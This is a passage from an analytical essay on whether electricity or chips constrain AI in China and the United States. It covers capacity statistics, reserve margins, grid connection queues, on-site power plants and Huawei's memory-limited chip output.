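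Comparing figures that cover different sets of producers can give implausible growth rates, even in professional reports. Lianhe states that Chinese output grew by 12.2% in 2025, to 10,580 TWh, while consumption grew by only 5.0%. Dividing 10,580 by 1.122 gives about 9,430 TWh for 2024, which is close to the large producers' 2024 output. Lianhe seems to have compared all producers in 2025 with only the large ones in 2024.

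### Direct current and alternating current

Solar panels generate direct current (DC), which inverters convert into the alternating current (AC) that the grid carries. Developers usually install more panel capacity than inverter capacity, because panels seldom reach their rated output. A solar farm therefore has two nameplate capacities. A farm with 130 MW of panels and 100 MW of inverters that delivers 210 GWh a year has a capacity factor of 24% in AC terms but about 18% in DC terms. If two countries had identical farms of this kind, the one that reported panel capacity would appear to have 30% more solar than the one that reported inverter capacity.

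EIA reports the capacity of large solar farms in AC. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) also labels China's official 315.07 GW as AC, which would make the US and Chinese figures comparable. The pv magazine India version omits the label and compares the 315 GW with several forecasts for 2026, of which only BloombergNEF's 273 GW is marked AC. A reader can't tell how much of the predicted decline comes from a change of units.

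The difference in ratings has little effect on the conversion in the table above. Utilisation hours are output divided by capacity, so multiplying them by capacity gives the output again, as long as the statisticians used the same rating both times. The close match between estimated and reported wind and solar output suggests that they did. Combining one country's capacity with another country's factor would cause an error. Applying the American 24.0% to China's 315 GW gives 76 GW, almost double the 39 GW that follows from Chinese hours. A difference in ratings could explain only part of that gap. Even if the Chinese figures were entirely in DC, converting the American factor to DC at the 1.3 ratio used here would still leave it about one and a half times the Chinese one.

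### Batteries

A battery has a nameplate rating in gigawatts, like a power plant, but it has to charge before it can discharge and loses some electricity in the process. Batteries make solar power far more useful by moving it from midday to the evening, but they add nothing to annual output. Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap* calculates that US batteries deliver about 26.7 GWh a day, or 0.2% of national consumption.

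EIA includes batteries in its annual additions, but China's headline figures leave them out. For the end of 2025, Lianhe lists 1,539 GW of thermal plants, 1,842 GW of wind and solar, 448 GW of hydropower and 63 GW of nuclear, which add up to the official total of 3.89 TW without any batteries. Official media separately reported more than 213 GW of grid storage, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), though some of that may be pumped hydropower that the total already includes.

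The 51 GW that Lehane gave for American additions in 2024 almost certainly includes batteries. It is close to EIA's final count of 50.5 GW in *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024*, of which only 30.8 GW was large-scale solar. WRI reports that battery installations rose by 39% in 2025, to nearly 16 GW, which implies about 11 GW in 2024. Without batteries, the United States added about 40 GW of generating capacity, compared with China's 429 GW. The ratio was therefore nearer eleven to one than eight to one, so OpenAI understated a gap it wanted to make look large.

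### Retirements

US plant owners retired about 9 GW of capacity in 2024, mostly coal and gas, which left the country with a net gain of about 41 GW including batteries and 30 GW without them.

China's gross and net additions are closer together. Its official total rose by 16.1% to 3.89 TW in 2025, an increase of about 540 GW. The energy administration's 543 GW therefore looks like a net figure, and the 550 GW that Lianhe takes from the China Electricity Council looks like a gross one. Retired plants would account for the difference of a few gigawatts. If OpenAI's figure of 429 GW for 2024 is also net, the comparable American figure is 30 GW, and China added about fourteen times as much that year.

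Subtracting retired nameplate capacity overstates the electricity a country loses, since the plants that close are often old ones that had been running little. Postponed retirements distort the comparison in the other direction. According to Modern Power Systems, US owners expected to close 8.0 GW of coal plants in 2025 but closed 2.6 GW, after the Department of Energy issued emergency orders to keep several large ones open. If the 5.4 GW that stayed open ran as much as the average American coal plant, it produced 2.6 GW on average, compared with the 3.0 GW that the year's new gas plants should produce. A government can therefore keep about as much electricity on the grid by delaying closures as developers add with new gas plants, but only the new plants appear in a count of additions.

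### Annual additions and national totals

A country's capacity additions in one year are a poor measure of how much electricity it has, and they vary widely from year to year. China added ten times as much nameplate capacity as the US in 2025, and may add only five times as much in 2026. In July, the China Electricity Council still expected about 400 GW of additions for 2026, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026), while American developers planned a record 86 GW.

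Those American plans will probably fall behind schedule. Developers had planned 63 GW for 2025, according to Renewables Now, and finished 53 GW. At the same completion rate, they would finish about 72 GW this year. China's figure also needs to be adjusted downward, because in February the Council expected the year's new plants to add only about 100 GW of effective generating capability. Liao (2026) reported in *China Electricity Council publishes its 2026 supply and demand forecast* that the Council compared this amount with the rise in peak demand.

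OpenAI also mixed up capacity and demand. *Electrons Are Destiny* says that China's 429 GW of new capacity "represented more than half of all global electricity growth in 2024", and gives the US share as 12%. The footnote leads to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2025*, but the corresponding page, *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, is about consumption. The claim is based on the finding, reported by PV Tech, that China accounted for half of the world's growth in electricity demand in 2024.

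The American 12% also roughly fits the growth in demand. Chinese demand grew by about 7% that year and American demand by 2.8%, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That is about 650 terawatt-hours for China and 120 for the US. If China accounted for half of the world's growth, the US accounted for about a tenth.

So OpenAI's statement is true of electricity, measured in terawatt-hours, but the number it gave is for capacity, measured in gigawatts. The demand figures are better evidence for the electricity argument than the capacity figures, because they measure electricity that people used, but they show a smaller lead for China. By OpenAI's own percentages, China's growth in demand was a little over four times America's, which is half the ratio between the capacity figures of 429 and 51 gigawatts. In 2025, when American demand grew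 by 2%, China's increase was five to six times as large as America's.

China's lead over the US is smaller in electricity than in installed capacity. At the end of 2025 China had about three times the installed capacity that EIA reports for the US. EIA generally publishes summer capacity, the most that plants can supply during the summer peak, which is lower than their nameplate rating. The US has 1.4 TW of nameplate capacity, according to the American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026), and by that measure China's lead is 2.8 to one. In 2025 China consumed 10,368 TWh of electricity, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), about 2.3 times the 4,429 TWh that large US power plants generated.

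China's lead over the United States is smaller in output than in capacity because wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity but only 22% of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). With the right units, and with batteries and retirements subtracted, China still has well over twice America's electricity and several times its growth.

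These quantities are large compared with what AI uses. China's average consumption rose by 56 GW in 2025, nearly twice the 30 GW that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of that year would draw at full power. The increase shows how much supply Chinese builders can add, but factories, homes and vehicles had already used those 56 GW, so they were not available for AI. Industry used 63% of China's electricity in the first ten months of 2026.

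The claim Chan repeated to Congress, that China built the equivalent of the whole US grid in four years, looks plausible on this evidence. If new plants ran as much as existing ones, China would need four to five years at the 2025 rate to add plants that match average US output. China's electricity consumption would take about nine years to grow by that amount at its current rate.

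## Spare electricity and what reaches data centres

China's electricity consumption grew in 2025 by only about half of what the year's new plants should be able to produce, so the country seems to have power to spare. Working out how much of it AI developers could use is harder, because a data centre that trains models draws power day and night, including on the hottest evening of the year, and can draw only what the lines to its site will carry.

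### What a reserve margin counts

Planners size a power system for the hour when demand is highest. Their usual measure of slack is the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

Estimates of a country's spare electricity depend on how its capacity is counted. A solar farm contributes nothing if demand peaks after dark, so planners credit each plant only with its firm capacity, the part of its rating they can count on at the peak. American grid operators estimate this by working out how much more demand the system could reliably serve with the plant than without it. Each new solar farm gets less credit as the amount of solar on a grid grows, because all the farms produce at the same hours. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, report that planners in some congested parts of Texas now give additional solar almost no credit.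 They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres.

The consultant David Fishman told Roytburg that China's reserve margin was 80–100%, a figure that makes sense only if plants are counted at their nameplate capacity. China had 4,010 GW of installed capacity in May 2026, according to Newsgd, and the summer's demand peaked at 1,557 GW, according to Mysteel. The table compares that peak with capacity counted in three ways.

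| Capacity counted | GW | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant at nameplate, May 2026 | 4,010 | 158% |
| Coal, gas, hydropower and nuclear at nameplate, end of 2025 | 2,050 | 32% |
| The same plants at 90%, plus 5% of wind and solar | 1,937 | 24% |

The 90% and 5% are assumptions that allow for coal plants under repair, low dams, and still evenings with little wind or solar power. Chinese planners may use other values, and grid batteries would add several points to the margin for the few hours they last. But reaching an 80% margin would require wind and solar to produce 41% of their total capacity while every other plant ran at its full rating. That can happen on a sunny midday, though planners can't rely on it after sunset. In 2014 the margins of China's regional grids averaged roughly 28%, so "never below 80%" can be true only of nameplate capacity, if it is true at all.

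Fishman compared a margin for China based on nameplate capacity with a 15% margin for American grids based on firm capacity. Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, defines the margin as the gap between peak demand and available generation, and gives 15% as the minimum that grids usually aim for. The US has about 1.4 TW of nameplate capacity, and its demand peaked at about 760 GW in July 2025. Calculated the way Fishman calculated China's, the US margin is about 84%, which is within the range he gave for China. China still has the larger margin on either basis.

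A big margin doesn't guarantee supply, either. China ran short of power in 2021 and 2022, and Murtaugh (2025), in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI Race*, dates the country's building spree from those shortages. In 2021 many coal plants could not recover the soaring cost of their fuel, and in 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan. Plants without coal or water still count towards capacity. Supply has been better more recently: iChongqing reported no rolling blackouts or forced rationing in the summer of 2025, and Sxcoal's *China's power supply stable as summer peak enters critical phase, NEA* reported in July 2026 that the grid had met three record peaks without asking customers to cut their use. Supply in some provinces was still tight enough that officials told them to prepare emergency plans, according to Yicai Global's *China Says Summer Power Load May Hit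 All-Time High Amid Hot Weather*.

### Goldman Sachs's 400 gigawatts

Goldman Sachs's forecast of 400 GW of spare Chinese capacity by 2030, which Chris Miller passed on to senators, is more careful because it uses "effective" capacity. It comes from a research note of 13 November 2025 by Hongcen Wei, Daan Struyven and Samantha Dart. *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch* (Cingari, 2025) reports that the 400 GW is 25% of the summer peak Goldman expects in 2030 and more than three times the roughly 120 GW it expects the world's data centres to need. Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) gives the same figures.

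Goldman estimates effective spare capacity in the US at 19%, down from 26% five years earlier. Its forecast for China in 2030 is about the level the US had in 2020. Goldman treats 15% as the critical level, and eight of the 13 US regional markets were already at or below it.

The estimate of 400 GW of spare capacity is sensitive to the demand forecast. If 400 GW is 25% of peak demand, the peak is 1,600 GW and effective capacity is 2,000 GW. In April 2026, China's energy administration expected a peak of 1,575–1,600 GW that year, according to GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2026). The actual peak was 1,557 GW, about 50 GW above 2025's. Four more years of growth at that pace would bring it to about 1,760 GW. With 2,000 GW of effective capacity, 240 GW would be spare, or 14% of the peak, which is below Goldman's critical level. China could avoid this by building more firm plants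 than Goldman assumed, and it may well do so, since it added 93 GW of coal and gas in 2025 alone.

The 400 GW also includes the reserve that any grid has to keep. A reserve of 15% of a 1,600 GW peak is 240 GW, which leaves 160 GW for new customers. That is still more than Goldman's figure of 120 GW for all the world's data centres, but that figure may be too low. Ostrovsky notes that AI data centres in the US alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

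China has much more electricity to spare outside peak hours, and Fishman's point about idle coal plants holds there. If Chinese thermal plants had run as much in 2025 as American gas plants did, they would have produced another 1,500 TWh. That is about three times the 479 TWh that Chinese data centres are expected to use in 2030, according to a forecast by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie quoted in Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

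### Who uses the electricity

In *Does China have a huge electricity advantage over the United States?*, Ritchie uses International Energy Agency data to show that most of China's electricity already goes to industry, while Americans use most of theirs in homes and commercial services. Per person, Americans use more than four times as much electricity at home as the Chinese do. Ritchie concludes that Chinese electricity growth is mainly about industrial capacity. That conclusion supports a forecast about factories better than one about AI.

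Data centres use 1.68% of China's electricity, rising to 3% by 2030, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives lower figures of 1.2% in 2025 and 2.3% in 2030. Based on China's total consumption in 2025, the two current shares equal 174 and 124 TWh a year, or average draws of 20 and 14 GW. Goldman estimates that data centres use 6% of American electricity, about 30 GW, and expects 11% by 2030.

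Growth on this scale would hardly strain China's total supply. Reuters quotes a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that China will consume 13,500 TWh in 2030, and 3% of that is about 405 TWh. Reaching that level from 174 TWh means adding about 46 TWh a year, less than a tenth of the 494 TWh by which Chinese consumption rose in 2025. In the US, 46 TWh would be about half of the 2025 increase. Judged by national totals alone, China could power its new data centres much more easily than the US could.

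### Surplus wind and solar in the west

China also loses some potential wind and solar electricity to curtailment, which happens when plants could produce more but the grid can't take it because demand is too low or the lines are full. China's solar curtailment rate reached 6.6% in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, according to Reuters. In Tibet the rates were 34% for solar and 30% for wind. The Strategist also puts curtailment in the western region above 30%.

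If the grid turned away 6% of the wind and solar electricity that China could have produced in 2025, that would be about 147 TWh, roughly what all the country's data centres used. Much of this surplus comes around midday. A data centre that ran only on surplus solar would leave its chips idle most of the time, and the chips cost far more than the electricity. Wood Mackenzie's *Powering China's data centres* describes coal as the bedrock that supplies data centres around the clock.

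The surplus is also a long way from most of the data centres. Wood Mackenzie finds that projects have concentrated on coastal cities, and expects Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang, all in the east, to account together for 148 TWh of data centre demand by 2030. China is trying both to carry electricity east and to put computers in the west. It plans to have more than 420 GW of west-to-east transmission capacity by 2030.

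Beijing's plan for where to put data centres, Eastern Data, Western Compute, dates from 2021–22. Sending data across the country through optical fibre should cost less than sending electricity, so western sites would take jobs that use a lot of energy while eastern sites handled those that need an instant reply. The west also has cooler weather and cheaper power. The Strategist reports that small solar projects there could sell electricity for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions.

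Local governments built quickly, and by 2024 the initiative had 633 large and very large data centres in operation. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming a hub, though the plan had not selected it. Many western sites then stood largely idle. The Strategist blames a shortage of fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and local customers, and notes that Beijing and Shanghai offered more generous vouchers to subsidise computing than parts of the west did. Xi Jinping complained about provinces all rushing into AI and computing power.

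Reuters and The Strategist also blame distance, saying remote sites answer users too slowly. That explanation is weaker for chatbots than for ordinary websites. Long and Lee (2025), two Goldman Sachs staff, calculate in *Bridging the Gap* that a signal takes about 170 milliseconds to get from New York to Tokyo, while ChatGPT can take 20 seconds to write a long answer. Training has no users waiting for a reply. If distance were the main obstacle, western sites should have filled up with training jobs, so the lack of cables, staff and customers probably matters more.

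In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) compares China's five-year energy plan for 2026–2030, released in late June, with the previous one. The old plan listed data centres under "new infrastructure", while the new one repeatedly describes "computing power" as an electricity load for planners to connect to clean energy, partly through "green direct connection" between the two. Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, places the largest data-centre clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where curtailment is high. He infers that Beijing wants computing to absorb excess wind and solar power.

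Officials are looking for someone to use western power more than developers are asking for it, much as Fishman described, which reverses the usual order of the electricity argument. Ma also cites a Goldman estimate that the largest US cloud companies outspend their four largest Chinese counterparts on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He thinks the new plan may increase Chinese spending. Whether more power would by itself raise China's AI output depends on its supply of chips.

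### Headroom on American grids

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate US grids' headroom for new demand as firm capacity minus peak demand minus the required reserve. In PJM, the grid that runs from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago and includes northern Virginia's data centres, the capacity auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a deficit of about 6.5 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect headroom across the country to turn negative by 2027. They forecast only about 15 GW a year of net new firm capacity, although American developers planned a record 86 GW of nameplate capacity for 2026.

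Researchers at Duke University reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 2025 by assuming that large new users could cut back briefly when the grid is most strained. (The researchers also call this curtailment, but here it means customers cutting their use.) Long and Lee quote their estimates that the existing system could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users give up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, and 126 GW if they give up 1%. Giving up 0.25% is equivalent to losing 22 hours a year at full power, and 1% to losing 88 hours. The interruptions would last 1.7 to 2.5 hours on average, and in 88% of the affected hours the users would keep at least half of their load.

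The two conclusions are compatible. A grid can have no spare capacity for a customer who insists on full power every hour but plenty for one who will cut back a few dozen times a year. The Duke figures therefore aren't comparable with Goldman's 400 GW, which is spare even at peak demand. China's spare capacity would also look much larger if its new customers agreed to cut back.

Data centre operators have traditionally refused to pause, and some still pay heavily for near-perfect supply. AI developers seem to care less about interruptions. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta aims to keep many of its AI data centres running only 99% of the time, which allows the same 88 hours of interruption a year as Duke's 126 GW case. Unplanned outages are harder to manage than planned reductions, so flexibility on this scale looks feasible for at least some of these data centres.

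There are still reasons for caution. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, which calls the Duke estimates "mind-boggling", is by Varun Sivaram, who also runs Emerald AI, a company that develops software for adjusting data centres' power use. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be adjusting their use if it were easy. An advisory board to the US energy secretary found that flexible workloads help with grid stress but do not remove the need for firm power, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. A site also cannot use a region's spare capacity until it is connected to the grid.

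### Queues and speculative requests

Connecting a new power plant or a very large customer to the grid takes years. Before the grid operator admits it, engineers simulate how it would change the flows on the network, and the utility builds any upgrades the simulation shows are needed. The median wait for a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Because the queue is first come, first served and cheap to join, developers file requests for projects without customers, or for the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72% of requests filed since 2000, and each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue.

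Connection queues are a poor measure of demand. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, and data centres accounted for over 87% of that. The grid's record peak demand is 91.1 GW, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classifies 311 GW of the data centre requests as phantom. That leaves perhaps 46 GW of serious requests, which would still be half of the record peak. New filings slowed after a Texas law required applicants to show control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept interruptions to their power supply.

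In the US, about 600 GW of proposed data centres still need a source of power and 183 GW have signed agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. Utilities can still postpone the date in a signed agreement. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive in time. The utilities often pay no penalty.

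### Power plants built on site

Developers who won't wait for a grid connection build their own plants, which engineers call "behind-the-meter" generation. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. In the first months of 2026 Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site capacity, according to SemiAnalysis, and Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines on one campus. Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM, the regional grid.

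Reserve margins and grid headroom don't include such plants, and national capacity totals may miss those with no grid connection. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 44 GW shortfall for American data centres by 2028 is projected demand minus projected supply, so it will be too high if it counts speculative projects or misses on-site plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect data centres to have more than 40 GW of on-site power by 2028, which supports Morgan Stanley's view of the grid but also suggests that developers will fill much of the gap themselves.

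On-site power plants can also be delayed. Oracle planned to run a large campus in New Mexico on gas turbines, but state regulators calculated that the turbines could emit far more nitrogen oxides than the permits Oracle had applied for would allow. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells. These also need gas, and the state's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. After federal regulators opened a full review in May, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

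### Is American power really the bottleneck?

Epoch AI thinks power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people believe. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued this in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Ostrovsky, also of Epoch AI, wrote in July 2026 that the US will "probably" keep up with demand, mainly because electricity costs little compared with chips. A company that can pay for the chips can outbid others for power, buy turbines or install solar panels and batteries. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. Ostrovsky thinks American generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, since inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly level.

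The news in 2026 has mostly been about delays. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the data firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due that year, totalling 16 GW, and expected 30–50% of them to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that another firm, SynMax, used satellite images and expected delays of more than three months at about 40% of the US sites due in 2026, though the companies deny it. By August, developers had not begun clearing land for some 20 of the 37 GW due in 2027. Since the median project takes about 18 months from the start of land clearing, SynMax expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts.

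Much of this is a failure to meet announced plans rather than a fall in construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) notes that Sightline counted a record of nearly 6 GW of additions in 2025 and expected more in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's list consists largely of publicly announced megaprojects, which are the most likely to slip, and that the two biggest cloud companies alone had more under construction than Sightline found in the whole country. Their own forecast for 2026 changed over six months by about 1% for the cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, but it has also predicted particular delays, so it is not simply promoting the industry.

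Data centre projects also face obstacles other than power. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment, and local opposition, as threats even to projects backed by big technology companies. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area.

Epoch AI makes a strong case that the US can get the power, but a weaker one about how soon. CSIS calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing, and its central measure is "speed-to-power", or how fast a new data centre can get its supply. A delay from 2027 to 2029 at one site is much longer than the gap of a few months that Huang and Graylin see between the two countries' best models. Developers with many sites can reduce the effect of a delay by shifting work between them. So far, they have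 also found ways around the grid quickly enough for total construction to keep growing.

### What spare power has to mean

Electricity counts as spare for AI only if it is firm, available at a particular site and connected by a particular date. The usable amount at each site is either the firm surplus left after reserves or the capacity that the lines, transformers and permits there will allow by that date, whichever is smaller. A national figure should be the sum of these amounts.

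Suppose, with invented numbers, that the west of a country has a firm surplus of 80 GW and the east is 20 GW short, so the national surplus is 60 GW. If western data centres will have connections for only 10 GW by 2028, then 10 GW of spare power can be used to train models that year. Building another 50 GW of plants in the west would raise the national surplus to 110 GW without changing the usable amount. Another 5 GW of connections would raise the usable amount to 15 GW.

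On-site plants add their full capacity to the supply available to data centres once they have fuel and permits, even if reserve margins never include them. Tibet's curtailed solar output becomes usable only when a transmission line or a customer reaches it. China's new direct connections between wind or solar farms and data centres could make some of the western surplus usable, provided that coal plants or batteries supply power at night.

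## Whether chips or electricity are scarce

Once electricity can reach a data centre, what it adds to a country's AI depends on whether there are chips to plug in. The computing power a country can use is the smaller of two amounts:

U = min(K, P ÷ w)

K is the country's stock of AI chips, in millions of H100-equivalents (H100e). P is the power, in gigawatts, that can reach data centres built for those chips, and w is the power each H100e needs, in kilowatts, including cooling and losses. The country can run only the smaller of K and P/w, so increasing the larger one doesn't let it run more chips.

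Suppose China has 2.8 million H100e that need 2 kW each, and 10 GW could reach AI data centres. That is enough power for 5 million H100e, so China can use all 2.8 million. If its grid and the power for AI both doubled, there would be enough for 10 million, but China would still use 2.8 million.

Suppose that American companies connect 11 GW of new AI data centres in a year and receive 10 million H100e that need 1.1 kW each, so there is just enough power for the chips. If chipmakers doubled their deliveries and nobody connected more power, the extra 10 million H100e would sit in warehouses.

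A country that is short of power can still gain from more chips if they are newer, because w depends on the chips, but a country that is short of chips gains nothing from more power. A 1.7 GW data centre can run about a million H100s, since each chip draws 700 watts and the whole site draws 2.44 times as much as its chips. With Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, which need about 1.1 kW per H100e, it could run 1.5 million H100e on the same supply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its newest architecture, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If that is right, the same site could run about 8 million H100e.

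So Jensen Huang was right that chips can make up for scarce energy, as long as the chips are newer. But his claim that energy can make up for scarce chips faces Dwarkesh Patel's objection that China would first have to make the chips.

### Kilowatts per H100-equivalent

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would need about 30 GW, or 1.5 kW each. A more conservative count of 15 million gives 2 kW each. Epoch AI's January 2026 database contained over 15 million H100e, which needed over 10 GW for the chips alone, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 0.67 kW per H100e, or 1.6 kW after multiplying by 2.44, so this other Epoch AI estimate is in the same range.

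ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock of AI compute in two independent ways, from the supply of chips and from the computing power needed to train and serve Chinese models. Both estimates are roughly 2.8 million H100e. At 1.5 to 2 kW each, two to three million H100e would need between 3 and 6 GW, which is at most about half a per cent of China's average electricity consumption in 2025 of about 1,180 GW.

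Chinese chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at 1,142 billion operations per joule, Nvidia's H100 at 1,413 billion and its B200 at 2,250 billion. The 910C therefore used about twice as much energy per operation as the B200.

The difference is larger for complete systems, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and the switches and optical links also use power. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 chips in one rack. CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation, at 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) compared with 0.81 for the Nvidia system. These figures come from a Weijin Research analysis that Rui Ma published in translation in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The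 US and China Feel It Differently*.

An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. Multiplying this rate by a system's energy per operation gives the system's power per H100-equivalent (H100e), and multiplying the result by 1.4 accounts for cooling and losses.

| Equipment | kW per H100e, racks only | kW per H100e, whole site | Power for 3 million H100e | Share of China's average consumption |
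|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by end of 2025 | – | 1.5–2.0 | 4.5–6.0 GW | 0.4–0.5% |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 3.4 GW | 0.3% |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 1.85 | 2.6 | 7.8 GW | 0.7% |

The Nvidia figure agrees with Epoch AI's data for Oracle's Abilene campus, which has 0.81 kW of computing equipment per H100e.

Even if every Chinese AI chip were as inefficient as those in CloudMatrix, together they would use well under 1% of the country's electricity. At 10 kW per H100e, nearly four times the CloudMatrix figure, three million H100e would need 30 GW, or 2.5%. The ChinaTalk researchers were confident only that their estimate of China's stock was within an order of magnitude, but even a stock ten times as large, made up entirely of CloudMatrix systems, would need 73 GW, or about 6% of consumption. Meeting that demand would take years of construction in the right places,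 but it would be feasible for a country whose average consumption rose by 56 GW in 2025.

### Why China is short of chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured by performance, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

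The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that Huawei will make 1–2% as much AI computing power as the US this year, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute. IFP's range for Huawei is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. At about 2.5 H100s per Nvidia B300, that is 160,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of two or more, but all are far below US output.

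Memory is the scarcest part of a Huawei chip. An AI chip does its arithmetic on a logic die, which sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply data fast enough to keep it working. A chipmaker needs both, so whichever is in shorter supply limits the number of finished chips. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the source of the chips' memory. The last column multiplies the number of chips by their rated performance, which is about half an H100 for the Ascend 950 models and three quarters for the 910C.

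| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only about a seventh of Huawei's computing output. The stockpile of foreign HBM came from a rush of buying before US export controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a user, in which the model reads the prompt, because that stage depends less on fast memory.

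Even the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. In October 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start producing an advanced type called HBM3E although as few as 20% of its chips were usable (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026), compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix (Popa, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026). A month later, no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its supplier (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year*, 2026). If the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM aren't produced, Huawei's output falls to about 760,000 H100e.

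Rising prices also point to a shortage. By September, Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

Logic dies are a smaller problem for now. Export controls prevent Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and its reported yields in 2025 were below 50%, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. But SMIC can make up for low yields by processing more wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck, because it could make millions of Ascend dies a month from 20,000 wafers, less than half of its advanced capacity.

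The limit will probably move again as Chinese memory improves. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers alone, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Together, these make a gap of nearly 200-fold in total computing power. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine-fold because Nvidia can use TSMC's denser transistors. The total gap would still be about 100-fold.

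Ascend chips may also perform below their ratings because their software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia's chips after failing to complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

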